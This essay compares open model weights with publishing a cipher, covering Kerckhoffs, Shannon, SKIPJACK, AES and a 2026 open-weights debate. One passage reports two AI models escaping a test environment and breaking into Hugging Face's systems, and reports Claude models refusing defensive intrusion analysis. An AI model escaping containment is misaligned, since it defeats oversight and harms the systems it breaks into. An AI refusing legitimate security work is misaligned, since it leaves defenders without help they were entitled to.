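# Kerckhoffs's Principle and Open Model Weights: Is Releasing a Trained Model Like Publishing a Cipher?

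## What Kerckhoffs's principle says

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule that a cipher must stay secure even when the opponent knows everything about it except the key, the short secret that its users share. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed it to the French army in 1883 in *La cryptographie militaire* ("Military Cryptography"). Cryptographers still follow it when designing ciphers, and security engineers have extended it to whole computer systems. More recently, it has come up in debates about artificial intelligence. Some developers let anyone download their trained models, and advocates of the practice compare it to publishing a cipher. How far the comparison holds depends on what the principle means, and people use its name for two claims that need different evidence.

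### Ciphers, algorithms and keys

A cipher turns a readable message into an unreadable one that the intended recipient can turn back. Its algorithm is the procedure, which is the same for everyone who uses the cipher. Its key is a secret value that selects one of the many ways the procedure can run. Julius Caesar wrote to friends in a cipher that moved each letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places. Here the algorithm is "move each letter forward n places" and the key is n. With n = 3, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN, and a recipient who knows n moves each letter back three places to read it.

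An opponent who knows Caesar's method can try all 25 possible shifts and read the message within minutes, so its secrecy depended almost wholly on other people not knowing the method. Adding more keys is not enough to fix this. If the key can be any reordering of the alphabet, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, far too many to try one by one, but the cipher can still be broken because the substitution preserves letter frequencies. E is the most common letter in English, so the most common symbol in a long message probably stands for E. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted text normally leave only one possible solution. To stay secure once its method is known, a cipher needs both a large number of possible keys and an algorithm that hides such patterns.

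### A cipher for an army

Kerckhoffs taught German in Paris. He was also a keen supporter of the constructed language Volapük, according to *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023). His article appeared in two parts in a French journal of military science, in January and February 1883. It drew on wide reading, citing twenty-six works on cryptology in about sixty pages (Guillot, *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire*).

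The problem that Kerckhoffs set himself was one of scale. A few people who want to exchange letters for a while can use any number of ingenious tricks. The commanders of an army need one system that will serve them all indefinitely. They cannot change their arrangements whenever they like, and they must not carry anything that would help the enemy read captured dispatches. For a system of that kind he set six requirements:

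1. It must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must do no harm if the enemy gets hold of it.
3. Correspondents must be able to pass on and memorise the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, with no mental strain and no long list of rules.

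The name "Kerckhoffs's principle" now refers to the second of these. In French it begins "Il faut qu'il n'exige pas le secret" (the system must not require secrecy). By "secret" Kerckhoffs meant the material part of a system, its tables, codebooks and devices, and he expressly excluded the key. He reasoned that if many people hold a secret codebook, the enemy may capture a copy in any engagement where one of them is present, even if nobody is a traitor. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help retake Mequinenza and Lerida. He condemned the codebook that the French army was using in 1883 for the same reason. An Austrian colonel's improved grille, a plate with holes that the writer rotates over the page, seemed to him indecipherable, but he rejected it as unfit for war because it depended on secrecy.

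Kerckhoffs expected the objection that no system could be completely indecipherable once the enemy knew it. He agreed that a mathematical guarantee was impossible under his conditions, but held that a practical one was possible. Shannon later showed that a system known to the enemy can still provide perfect secrecy, meaning that the enemy learns nothing about a message's content by intercepting it. This requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages, so nobody could memorise the key for a long correspondence.

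The practical argument for the rule is that a leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked algorithm. An algorithm is built into equipment, manuals and training that thousands of people share. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in a textbook chapter on information security, point out that when a secret design leaks, its owners must replace the whole system. If only a key leaks, users can choose another without analysing the cipher's strength again. Whatever must stay secret should therefore be small and easy to replace. Some officers excused weak ciphers on the ground that one could always change the key, but Kerckhoffs warned that nobody should count on changing keys on time in the middle of a long campaign.

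### Shannon's maxim and open design

Shannon gave the rule its mathematical form. He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, … , Tₘ, one for each key. Enciphering a message M with key i produces the cryptogram E = TᵢM, and a recipient who knows i applies the inverse transformation to recover M. The algorithm is like a machine, and the key is like the position of a dial on it. Shannon then assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", which cryptographers call Shannon's maxim. Under this assumption, the enemy has the full list of transformations and the probability of each key, but doesn't know which key the users picked. All the secrecy comes from that uncertainty. A system with only one possible key therefore has no secrecy, since the enemy knows everything the recipient knows.

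He defended the assumption that the enemy knows the system against the objection that real enemies often do not, saying that it is pessimistic and therefore safe. It is also realistic in the long run, because users must expect the enemy to discover the system.

Computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the rule beyond ciphers in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of its eight principles for designing the mechanisms that control who may read or change stored information was open design: "The design should not be secret." Protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a design. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that many reviewers can examine an open mechanism without weakening it, that sceptical users can check that it suits their purpose, and that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system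 secret.

### Two claims under one name

Only the last of those grounds is Kerckhoffs's. It is the robustness claim, that a system must stay secure when the opponent knows its design. The other two concern what people gain by reading a design, and they support the publication claim, that designers should publish their designs so that others can find the flaws. Whether a design is robust doesn't depend on who has seen it, whereas the publication claim is a prediction that outsiders will look for flaws, find them, and do more good than harm by finding them.

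The publication claim has a separate history. Saltzer and Kaashoek quote a book on locks from 1853, thirty years before Kerckhoffs's article, in which A. C. Hobbs defended the open discussion of lock-picking. Hobbs argued that burglars already knew the weaknesses and that honest owners needed to know them too. Kerckhoffs came close to this position when he urged the war ministry to accept only a system that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they wished. But he wanted open teaching so that officers would learn how codebreakers work and stop making the blunders that give keys away, not as a way to find faults in the cipher. Shannon's maxim did not require publication, and his own theory first appeared in a confidential report in 1946.

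Saltzer and Schroeder noted this gap in a footnote. They wrote that people generally accepted that a mechanism should not depend on the attacker's ignorance, but that some, especially those used to military security, would still keep the design secret. Their reason was that secrecy makes an attack harder and, above all, increases the attacker's risk of getting caught. People who hold this view can consistently accept the robustness claim in full while rejecting the publication claim.

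The US National Security Agency (NSA) followed this principle even for a cipher it kept secret. In April 1993 the US government announced an encryption scheme for sensitive but unclassified communications, based on a secret NSA cipher named SKIPJACK. Two agents would each hold part of every device's key, so that officials with legal authority could decrypt an intercepted call. To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts study the cipher. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) assumed that the attacker knew the algorithm and concluded that the cipher's strength "does not depend on the secrecy of the algorithm". They saw no significant risk of an attack much faster than trying all 2⁸⁰ keys. SKIPJACK came from a family of ciphers that the NSA had developed to protect all levels of classified data, and the agency had designed and tested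 it in the same way as the ciphers that guard its most sensitive information.

The government had other reasons for keeping SKIPJACK secret. Anyone who knew the algorithm could have built devices that worked with the official ones but left out the part that gave officials access. Opponents could also have learned from it how the NSA designs its classified ciphers. The Department of Defense (1998) declassified SKIPJACK in June 1998 and stated that the decision did not extend to other classified NSA algorithms.

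The case for SKIPJACK's robustness may have been sound, but secrecy did prevent outsiders from checking it. Brickell and colleagues had about five weeks between their first meeting and their report. They wrote that an evaluation on the NSA's scale would have taken many years of labour, so they concentrated on reviewing the agency's own process and added several tests, which they ran on an NSA computer. The public had to take the word of five people, who themselves relied a good deal on the NSA. The Crypto Museum recounts that in 1994 the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze found a serious weakness, not in the cipher itself but in the surrounding key-holding scheme, that allowed a user to bypass the officials' access.

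### What publication needs in order to work

Whether publishing a design for everyone to check works depends on conditions that the robustness claim does not include. One condition is that competent people do the checking. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe how a committee drew up Wired Equivalent Privacy, an early standard for protecting WiFi traffic. The process was open in principle, but members had to pay a substantial fee, which apparently kept security researchers away. When researchers did examine the finished standard, they immediately found several problems.

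Reviewers also need a design they can read. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be as small and simple as possible because a mistake that opens an unwanted path does not show up in normal use. Someone has to find it by checking the design line by line, which works only if the design is small. Knowing the designer's reasons helps too. SKIPJACK's designer gave the five reviewers a full description of the algorithm and the rationale for each feature, and they reported that discussing the rationale of related ciphers increased their confidence.

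Finally, designers and reviewers have to agree on what counts as a flaw, and for ciphers they largely do. Brickell and colleagues defined a shortcut attack as one that finds the key or the message in much less time than trying every key. Anyone who claims to have such an attack can describe it for others to check. By this standard, a large number of keys isn't enough to make a cipher secure. The reordered alphabet has over 300 times as many keys as SKIPJACK, but a patient amateur can break it by hand.

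Saltzer and Kaashoek observe that a single hole shows a system is insecure, while showing that it is secure would mean ruling out every possible hole. Publishing a design can, however, produce a record of failed attempts to break it. The value of that record depends on who made the attempts and what material they had to work with. Public competitions for new ciphers, such as the one that produced the standard cipher AES, are organised to build up such a record.

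### Carrying the argument over to AI

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what people who work on AI can learn from this experience. Security through obscurity means relying on an opponent not knowing how a system works. They call the opposite approach "security by transparency" and trace it to Kerckhoffs. Doing so blurs the two claims, since most of the benefits they describe come from publication and scrutiny, which his second requirement doesn't cover.

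They draw three parallels between computer security and AI. The first is that both fields deal with systems too complicated to describe fully. Security engineers cannot fully define "secure" for such a system, so they write threat models that state explicitly which attacks it should withstand, under what conditions, and which attacks are not covered. The authors find that AI researchers have put more work into stating what their systems guarantee than into stating what they do not. The second parallel is the "many eyes" argument. Security improved as companies began to invite and pay for reports of flaws, and as researchers published attacks together with remedies. AI researchers today meet obstacles that security researchers remember, such as terms of service that forbid the necessary tests. The third is that most people cannot judge encryption or AI for themselves and often cannot avoid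 either, so they depend on institutions that let experts check on their behalf.

This is a persuasive argument for outside scrutiny of AI, backed by decades of practice, but it gives much less support to any particular kind of release. Hall and colleagues say that their approach does not call for disclosing every detail of a system, and they report little consensus on which kinds of access to a model are necessary or sufficient. A company could meet much of what they ask without publishing its model, by protecting researchers who report problems and stating clearly what the model is not safe for. Even for ordinary software, they cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly.

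They also acknowledge the case for hiding things. A builder who applies every known protection and then conceals the design may well make an attack harder, since the attacker must first work out what the design is. But they object to relying on concealment, because it gives a false sense of security and, over time, weakens designs by keeping useful criticism away.

Shannon's theory gives a way to estimate how much protection a secret design adds. If the enemy does not know which of several ciphers the users chose, he suggested, one can count that choice as part of the key. Three equally likely designs then multiply the work of a search by at most three. A thousand designs add about as much as ten more bits of key, which the users could have had by lengthening the key. Everyone who uses the system shares this extra protection, and once it is lost, nobody can restore it by choosing a new key.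 The estimate fits a brand-new design less well, because the enemy has no list of candidates to search. For that case, Shannon relied on his expectation that the enemy would eventually learn the system. The estimate also leaves out the military argument that attackers risk detection when they must probe a live system to learn how it works.

### What a trained model consists of

Applying the principle to AI requires some terms for the parts of a model. Neural networks turn inputs into outputs through long chains of simple arithmetic. The architecture specifies how many layers of calculation there are and how each feeds the next. The weights are the numbers by which the network multiplies the values passing through it. People choose the architecture, and training sets the weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the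 desired ones, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. A network with a single weight w that computes w × input, trained on examples in which 2 should give 6 and 5 should give 15, would end up with w close to 3. Large models have billions or trillions of weights, and no single weight is related so simply to what the model does.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, usually without the training data or the full training code. People who download it have white-box access, which means they have the complete description of the model, including every weight. They can inspect each intermediate result and change any number to see what happens. People who use a model only through a company's website have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and see outputs. In the 2026 dispute over open weights, advocates treated the step from black-box to white-box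 access as the counterpart of publishing a cipher.

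## The claim that open weights work like a published cipher

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft with leading it and counts 235 signatories by 2 August. A day later Microsoft put the number above 270. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the campaign to the arrival of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost. The US government was considering action against such models at the time.

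Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. On safety, they compare open weights with open-source software, which in their view showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They warn that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, whereas a broad community can examine open models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They do not name Kerckhoffs, but Hall and colleagues trace the same contrast between transparency and obscurity to him.

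### Examining behaviour and seeing inside

The signatories define open-weight models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". Inspecting a model can mean examining its behaviour, which requires only black-box access, or looking inside it to work out why it behaves that way, which requires white-box access. Suppose a programmer makes a program misbehave whenever a message contains a certain phrase. Testers will discover this only if they happen to try the phrase, but someone who reads the source code can find the line that checks for it. Reviewers can read a published cipher in the same way.

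Holding the weights makes a model's behaviour easier to examine. Testers can run the model as often as they can afford, without anyone's permission, and no company can alter it between tests. But a company could provide much of this by giving outside testers generous access to a fixed version of a closed model. The work the signatories expect from the community is mostly testing of this kind, such as benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Only the word "inspect" and the appeal to transparency suggest anything closer to reading a published cipher.

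Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) goes further, calling open systems "open to scrutiny by anyone and easier to evaluate" and contrasting them with closed models, whose inner workings only the developers' own staff examine. This implies that outsiders can examine the inner workings of an open model. But in the incident it then describes, an open model was useful because it would do the work required, and nobody had to read its weights. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because it resembled an attack. They then got useful results from an open-weight model by the Chinese company Z.ai.

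### An appeal to Kerckhoffs

In November 2026, the cryptographers Liu, Jia and colleagues argued in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* that Kerckhoffs's principle now calls for an "Open Oracle", meaning public, auditable AI for testing ciphers, and that open-weight models provide a practical foundation for it. They used teams of AI agents to attack weakened versions of two standards, the cipher AES and the hash function Keccak. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, and a collision is two messages with the same fingerprint. The agents found a collision in a version of Keccak with six rounds of scrambling, which solved a public challenge that had stood for fifteen years. The full standard has 24 rounds, so it remains safe.

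Their reasons are that researchers who hold a model can keep using the same version, so that others can repeat the work. They can also connect it to their own computers and mathematical software, and avoid the refusals that interrupt legitimate research on commercial platforms. These reasons have little to do with reading weights. The evidence for the collisions doesn't depend on openness either. Liu and colleagues used both proprietary and open models, and anyone can confirm the results with a short script in under a tenth of a second, whichever model found them. Because readers can check the answer without trusting the model, cryptanalysis is a poor guide to the many uses of AI in which people have to take the answer on trust.

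### "We can't see inside the model"

The best-known objection came a year before the letter, from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In an interview for the Big Technology Podcast on 30 July 2025, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him whether open-source models might become good enough to replace Anthropic's. According to the transcript at The Singju Post, Amodei replied that open source works differently in AI because people can read the source code of ordinary software, but "we can't see inside the model". He said many of the benefits of people building on one another's work therefore don't carry over in the same way. He called open source a "red herring" and said he cared only whether a rival's model was better.

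Amodei was talking about competition, not safety, and reports of his remark differ. Fortune (2025) reported his view that large language models are fundamentally opaque. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* gives a more defensible version, in which people can see the weights but cannot truly understand what happens inside. Taken literally, the remark is false, since anyone with the weights can look at every number and every intermediate result. Amodei added that Anthropic was exploring ways for cloud customers to study a model's activations, the values that pass through it as it runs. In an essay on interpretability, he described how researchers had begun to see inside what experts had for decades considered inscrutable black boxes.

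The opacity he described also affects closed models. He did not exempt Anthropic's own models, even though its engineers have always had white-box access to them. His remark weakens one argument for releasing weights, but it is not a reason to withhold them.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) had made a more detailed version of the objection in *Open-Access AI*. They accept that open weights let people all over the world attack a model and report what they find. In open-source software, someone who finds a security bug can often work out much of why it occurs and how to prevent it. They doubt that the same is true of weights. A model might overuse the word "delve" because its training text included a lot of formal Nigerian English, but outsiders who notice this can only guess at the cause. In a later law review article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) go beyond the software analogy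 and treat the openness of each component of an AI system as a separate question.

When Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July 2026, in a statement of Anthropic's position, he did not return to the question of whether outsiders learn anything by inspecting weights. He denied ever having advocated a ban and agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control. But he rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He and the signatories both rely mainly on tests to find out whether a model is safe, so they are closer on that question than their dispute suggests.

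### Who stands to gain

Many of the signatories profit when people run open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers. Companies that release open weights earn money by adapting models for customers, hosting them and selling agents built on them, as Brookings explains. A few signatories, such as Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, have a more direct interest in looking inside models. Axios reported that Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's main rivals in selling closed models, did not sign at first but later did.

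Anthropic makes its money from closed models, and critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety concerns to protect that business. Amodei conceded that a ban on Chinese models would shield US companies from competition, but said that this had never been his goal. The suspicion has a long history in computer security. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) observes that software vendors have every incentive to argue for secrecy because it hides flaws and protects intellectual property. It adds that AI companies have used similar arguments to justify keeping models secret.

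### When openness improves security

Park and Park also set out to prove that secrecy helps attackers, as security engineers had long believed from experience. In their mathematical model, hackers choose which systems to search for flaws. Good hackers report the flaws they find so that the owner can fix them, and bad hackers exploit them. Each hacker has a score that rises with skill, and the chance of finding a flaw first is that score divided by the total score of everyone searching the same system, so two equally skilled rivals have an even chance. Hackers must spend resources to examine a closed system but not an open one.

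Suppose exploiting a flaw is worth $100 to a bad hacker, reporting it is worth $10 to a good one, and examining the closed system costs $20. No good hacker will examine the closed system, but a bad one will, even with a one-in-four chance of success. Park and Park prove more generally that when enough hackers are at work and bad ones tend to have more to gain than good ones, bad hackers are more likely to find the flaws first in a closed system than in an open one.

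The proof requires that at least some good hackers can examine the open system for free. It does not immediately cover cases where everyone faces even a small cost, although Park and Park expect openness to be better there too. It also matters that someone repairs the flaws that good hackers report. Releasing weights removes many obstacles to testing a model, but whether it also makes the model easy to understand, and so to repair, depends on what kind of thing the weights are.

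### What corresponds to the cipher?

*Increased security through open source* (2008) noted that it is not obvious whether Kerckhoffs's principle covers only the design of ordinary software or the finished program as well. In Kerckhoffs's day there was hardly any difference between a system's design and its implementation, but modern designs are so complex that programmers struggle to implement them correctly. Trained models raise a similar question with more possible answers. The weights could correspond to a cipher's algorithm, its key, a compiled program or a table of constants, and each comparison leads to a different view of what publishing them achieves.

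### Weights as the algorithm

The simplest comparison treats the weights as the algorithm. People often make it without noticing. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, for example, likens open-weight AI to software whose creator releases the "raw code". The comparison is partly right, because white-box access reveals the model's whole calculation. If it held fully, publishing weights would bring all the benefits of publishing a cipher. Reviewers could read the model, question the reason for each part and build up a record of failed attacks.

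People write a cipher's algorithm and choose each step for a reason. Reviewers can ask what a step is for, as the five experts who studied SKIPJACK did. They can also judge the algorithm by an agreed standard for flaws. But training sets a model's weights automatically, so even the developers can't give a reason for any particular one. The weights also don't specify what the model should do, so a reviewer who finds an odd pattern in them has no specification that would show whether it is a flaw.

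### Weights as the key

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, instead compare a network's weights to a cipher's key. They write a cipher as a function Eₖ with a key k, and a neural network as a function f_θ with weights θ, so the architecture corresponds to the algorithm. Recovering the weights by querying the network is then much like working out a cipher's key by having chosen messages enciphered. Carlini and colleagues adapted a codebreaking technique and recovered about 100,000 weights from a small network in under an hour, with about three million queries. Their copy's output matched the original's to within 0.00000003 on every input.

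If weights are a key, Kerckhoffs's principle implies that developers should publish the architecture and keep the weights secret. The principle would then be an argument against open weights, although some people cite it in favour of them.

The comparison suits the attack that Carlini and colleagues studied, though they note that it is imperfect even there. A cipher has to be reversible, for instance, while a network typically reduces a large input, such as an image, to a few numbers. The comparison is more seriously flawed as a guide to publication, because a cipher's security comes from its algorithm, while a model's behavior depends on its weights. Users can pick a cipher key at random, so reviewers who approve a good cipher have in effect approved it for every key. A network with random weights produces gibberish, and two models with the same architecture can behave in opposite ways.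 Reviewers could study every detail of an architecture without learning whether a model built on it gives safe medical advice. Users also cannot replace leaked weights as they would a leaked key, because new weights require another expensive training run.

### Weights as a compiled program

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, a long series of basic instructions for a processor. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's weights to the binary and its architecture to the processor. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) pairs open-weight models, in its table of release options, with proprietary desktop software, which people can install and run without getting the source code.

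On this view, publishing weights is useful mainly to specialists willing to reverse-engineer them. Someone reverse-engineering a binary must first work out what the program stores in each part of memory. The statement y = x + 5 means little until the reader knows that x is, say, a delivery date. Olah argues that a weight is similar, because it describes how one value inside the network affects a later one, and nobody can interpret it without knowing what the two values stand for. Reverse engineers have often eventually understood very large binaries, and he thinks researchers can aim to do the same with networks. If they succeed, weights that developers have already published will become more informative as the tools improve.

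A binary, however, is compiled from source code. Its parts reflect ideas that programmers had in mind, and its vendor can usually produce the readable version. Nobel and colleagues note that Apple could build its own operating system on earlier open-source projects because it had their source code and not just the compiled programs. Even the developer of a trained model has no readable original. Most bytes in a computer's memory hold one thing, but Olah acknowledges that many neurons, the units that carry values through a network, do not have a single clear meaning. This also makes it much harder to divide the network into parts that a person can understand separately.

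### Weights as a table of constants

Many ciphers contain an S-box, a small fixed table that replaces one short block of bits with another. If the designers don't explain the table, readers can still run the cipher and attack it, but they can't tell whether the designers chose the numbers for strength or because they knew of a weakness the numbers create. If weights are like an enormous S-box, publishing them lets people test the model exactly as it is but gives them no reason to trust the numbers.

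This comparison highlights the missing reasons, but it wrongly suggests that someone is withholding them. A cipher's designers choose the table and could explain it, whereas AI developers never choose individual weights. The comparison also makes the weights seem harder to interpret than they are. Olah mentions neurons in an image-recognition network that detect curves and cars, so outsiders can discover what at least some of the numbers do. The compiled program is therefore a better comparison, as long as readers remember that nobody has the source code.

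### How much there is to read

The S-box in AES has 256 one-byte entries, which follow from a short formula. At one entry per second, a person could read it in just over four minutes. Moonshot AI has released the weights of its model Kimi K3, as the Chinese outlet 36Kr reported in *Kimi K3正式开源，3万亿模型权重全球开放* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, and reading them at one per second would take about 88,700 years.

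Moonshot divided much of Kimi K3 into 896 sub-networks, or "experts", and only 16 of them are active at a time. Someone tracing a single step could therefore skip most of the weights. But different inputs activate different experts, so a reviewer who wants to rule out a behaviour has to consider them all.

Reviewers can use a computer to check an S-box completely, rather than relying on reading it. The computer can try all 256 inputs and then every pair of them. This check shows that for any given non-zero input difference and any given output difference, either 0, 2 or 4 inputs fit. Liu and colleagues report that their agents used this property to find one kind of collision in a hash function built from seven of the ten rounds of AES, and that the winning run took about nine seconds on a laptop. Nobody can check a language model this way, because there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible prompts even if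 each is only 100 words long and drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

Size alone does not prevent review. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has tens of millions of lines of source code, also more than one person can read carefully. But its programmers have divided it into named files and functions and written comments explaining the difficult parts. A reviewer worried about passwords can find the code that handles them, see which other parts use it, and leave most of the rest to colleagues. A thousand people dividing up Kimi K3's weights would take about 89 years to read them all, and would find no names or comments to guide them.

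Computers can read the weights far faster than that, but they have no labels to go by either. Olah thinks a program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but he calls the prospect of one whose memory isn't divided into meaningful variables "terrifying". A regular structure would help even without labels. If a trillion weights followed from a short formula, as the AES S-box does, reviewers could study the formula and have a computer confirm that the weights match it. Developers have no such formula to publish, so reviewers must first work out how the weights are organised, which programmers and cipher designers would have written down for their own work.

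## How reviewers come to trust a published cipher

AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is probably the clearest success of publishing a cipher for anyone to attack. NIST, the US standards agency, called for candidates in 1997, chose a design by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen in 2000, and issued the standard in 2001. Web browsers, Wi-Fi, mobile networks and bank cards now use AES, and almost every modern desktop or phone processor has built-in instructions for it, according to Mouha's *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021). Outsiders could judge the design because of what NIST and the designers published with it.

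### What reviewers receive

NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) specifies the cipher in about forty pages. The encryption procedure takes 14 lines of pseudocode (a simplified notation for programs). Another 18 lines expand the user's key into round keys, one for each stage of the cipher. The standard also includes a worked example with every intermediate value, and NIST provides more test vectors (sample messages and keys with the correct outputs) online.

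The standard contains little explanation of the cipher's design, so reviewers turn to Daemen and Rijmen's 45-page proposal from 1999. In it, the designers explain why they chose each component, describe the attacks they tried, and define what would count as a failure. NIST posts the proposal online with the designers' *Note on naming* (2003) as a cover sheet.

### One round of AES

AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, encrypts 16 bytes at a time. A byte is eight bits, usually written as two hexadecimal digits, so 0x53 stands for 01010011. The cipher arranges the bytes in a grid of four rows and four columns, mixes in the first round key, and then runs ten rounds. Each round has four steps, shown here with numbers from the first round of NIST's example:

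1. SubBytes replaces every byte with its entry in the S-box. In the top left corner, 0x19 becomes 0xd4.
2. ShiftRows moves the second row one place to the left, the third row two places and the fourth row three. Bytes that drop off the left end return on the right. Four bytes that shared a column now stand in four different columns.
3. MixColumns combines the four bytes in each column, so that each new byte depends on all four old ones. The first column changes from d4, bf, 5d, 30 to 04, 66, 81, e5.
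4. AddRoundKey combines the grid with a round key by XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. In the top left corner, 0x04 and the key byte 0xa0 give 0xa4.

Daemen and Rijmen explain even the small irregularities in their cipher's design. The cipher mixes in a key before the first round because an attacker could undo any step applied before the first key. The last round leaves out MixColumns to make encryption and decryption more alike. In their analysis, this omission does not change the cipher's security.

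### Recomputing the S-box

The S-box follows a rule with two stages, from which a reader can derive any entry. The entry for 0x53, for example, is 0xed.

The first stage uses a special arithmetic for bytes. Multiplication works like long multiplication in binary, except that XOR replaces addition, so nothing carries. The product may be longer than eight bits, so the final result is the remainder after dividing it, again without carrying, by the fixed pattern 100011011. Mathematicians call the 256 bytes with this arithmetic a finite field. Every byte except zero has an inverse, a byte that multiplies with it to give 1. For example, the inverse of 0x53 is 0xca, because multiplying 01010011 by 11001010 gives 11111101111110, and dividing that by 100011011 leaves 1.

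The second stage applies a fixed linear map, then XORs the result with the constant 0x63. Each bit the map produces is the XOR of five bits of the inverse: the bit in the same position and the bits four, five, six and seven places higher, wrapping around from the top bit to the bottom. The map turns 0xca into 0x8e, and the XOR with 0x63 gives 0xed, as in the table. Zero has no inverse, so the first stage leaves it unchanged and the second turns it into 0x63. A short program can check all 256 entries this way.

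Daemen and Rijmen also explain why they chose this rule. They wanted a reversible table with no strong statistical link between its input and output bits, and one that made it hard to predict how a change in the input would affect the output. Inversion in the field meets these criteria very well, but its algebraic formula is so simple that attackers might try to write the cipher as an equation and solve it from enough samples, so they added the linear map to complicate the formula. They picked the constant so that no byte maps to itself or to itself with every bit flipped. They took the pattern 100011011 because it comes first in a textbook's list of suitable ones.

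These reasons leave the designers little freedom to plant a secret weakness. Daemen and Rijmen add that anyone who suspects such a weakness could swap in a different S-box, since even an average one would probably resist the two main kinds of statistical attack. The designers of DES, the standard that AES replaced, had published their S-boxes without explaining their choices.

Readers can measure how well the AES substitution table meets each design criterion and compare it with alternatives, so they do not have to take the designers' word for their motives. In a typical random table, the most likely effect of a change in the input has a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 16, compared with 1 in 64 in the AES table.

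### From the table to a bound

That last figure matters because of differential cryptanalysis, which Eli Biham and Adi Shamir introduced. The attacker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and looks for a difference that appears near the end of the cipher more often than it would by chance. The attacker can then test guesses about the last round key by working backwards and checking whether that difference appears.

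In AES, only the S-boxes make it uncertain how a difference between two messages will change. AddRoundKey changes both messages in the same way, so their difference stays the same. ShiftRows and MixColumns change the difference predictably. At an S-box, the attacker's prediction of the output difference holds for at most 4 of the 256 possible inputs, so it is correct with a probability of at most 4/256, or 2⁻⁶.

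A trail is a prediction of the difference between two messages at every step of the cipher. An S-box is active if the messages differ in the byte that enters it. Each active S-box multiplies the trail's probability by at most 2⁻⁶, so Daemen and Rijmen designed the other steps to give every trail many active S-boxes.

If a column contains any difference, the number of differing bytes before MixColumns plus the number after it is at least five. If the messages differ in one byte, they therefore differ in four after the first MixColumns. ShiftRows moves those four bytes to four different columns, and the second MixColumns spreads the difference to all 16 bytes. At best for the attacker, the third MixColumns reduces each column from four differing bytes to one. This trail has 1, 4, 16 and 4 active S-boxes in its four rounds, for a total of 25.

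Daemen and Rijmen prove that every trail over four rounds has at least 25 active S-boxes. The first two rounds contain at least five for each column that has a difference at the start of round two, and the last two rounds contain at least five for each column that has a difference at the start of round four. Because ShiftRows moves the bytes of each column into different columns, the two column counts add up to at least five, which gives a minimum of 5 × 5 = 25.

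The probability of any single trail over four rounds is therefore at most (2⁻⁶)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰. There are 2¹²⁸ 16-byte messages, which form 2¹²⁷ pairs with any given difference. Even if an attacker used every pair, the expected number that follow the trail would be at most 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million. A similar proof covers linear cryptanalysis, which exploits statistical links between input and output bits. Testing could not have established these bounds, because they apply to every trail and every key. Reviewers could derive them because they knew how the S-box behaves and how the other steps combine with it.

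### What the bound leaves open

The proof limits the probability of each trail separately, but many trails can begin and end with the same differences, and an attacker benefits from their combined probability. Multiplying the probabilities for individual S-boxes is also an approximation. Daemen and Rijmen present the absence of likely trails as necessary for security, but do not claim that it is sufficient. They also looked for attacks that exploit clusters of trails and, for six or more rounds, found none faster than trying every key.

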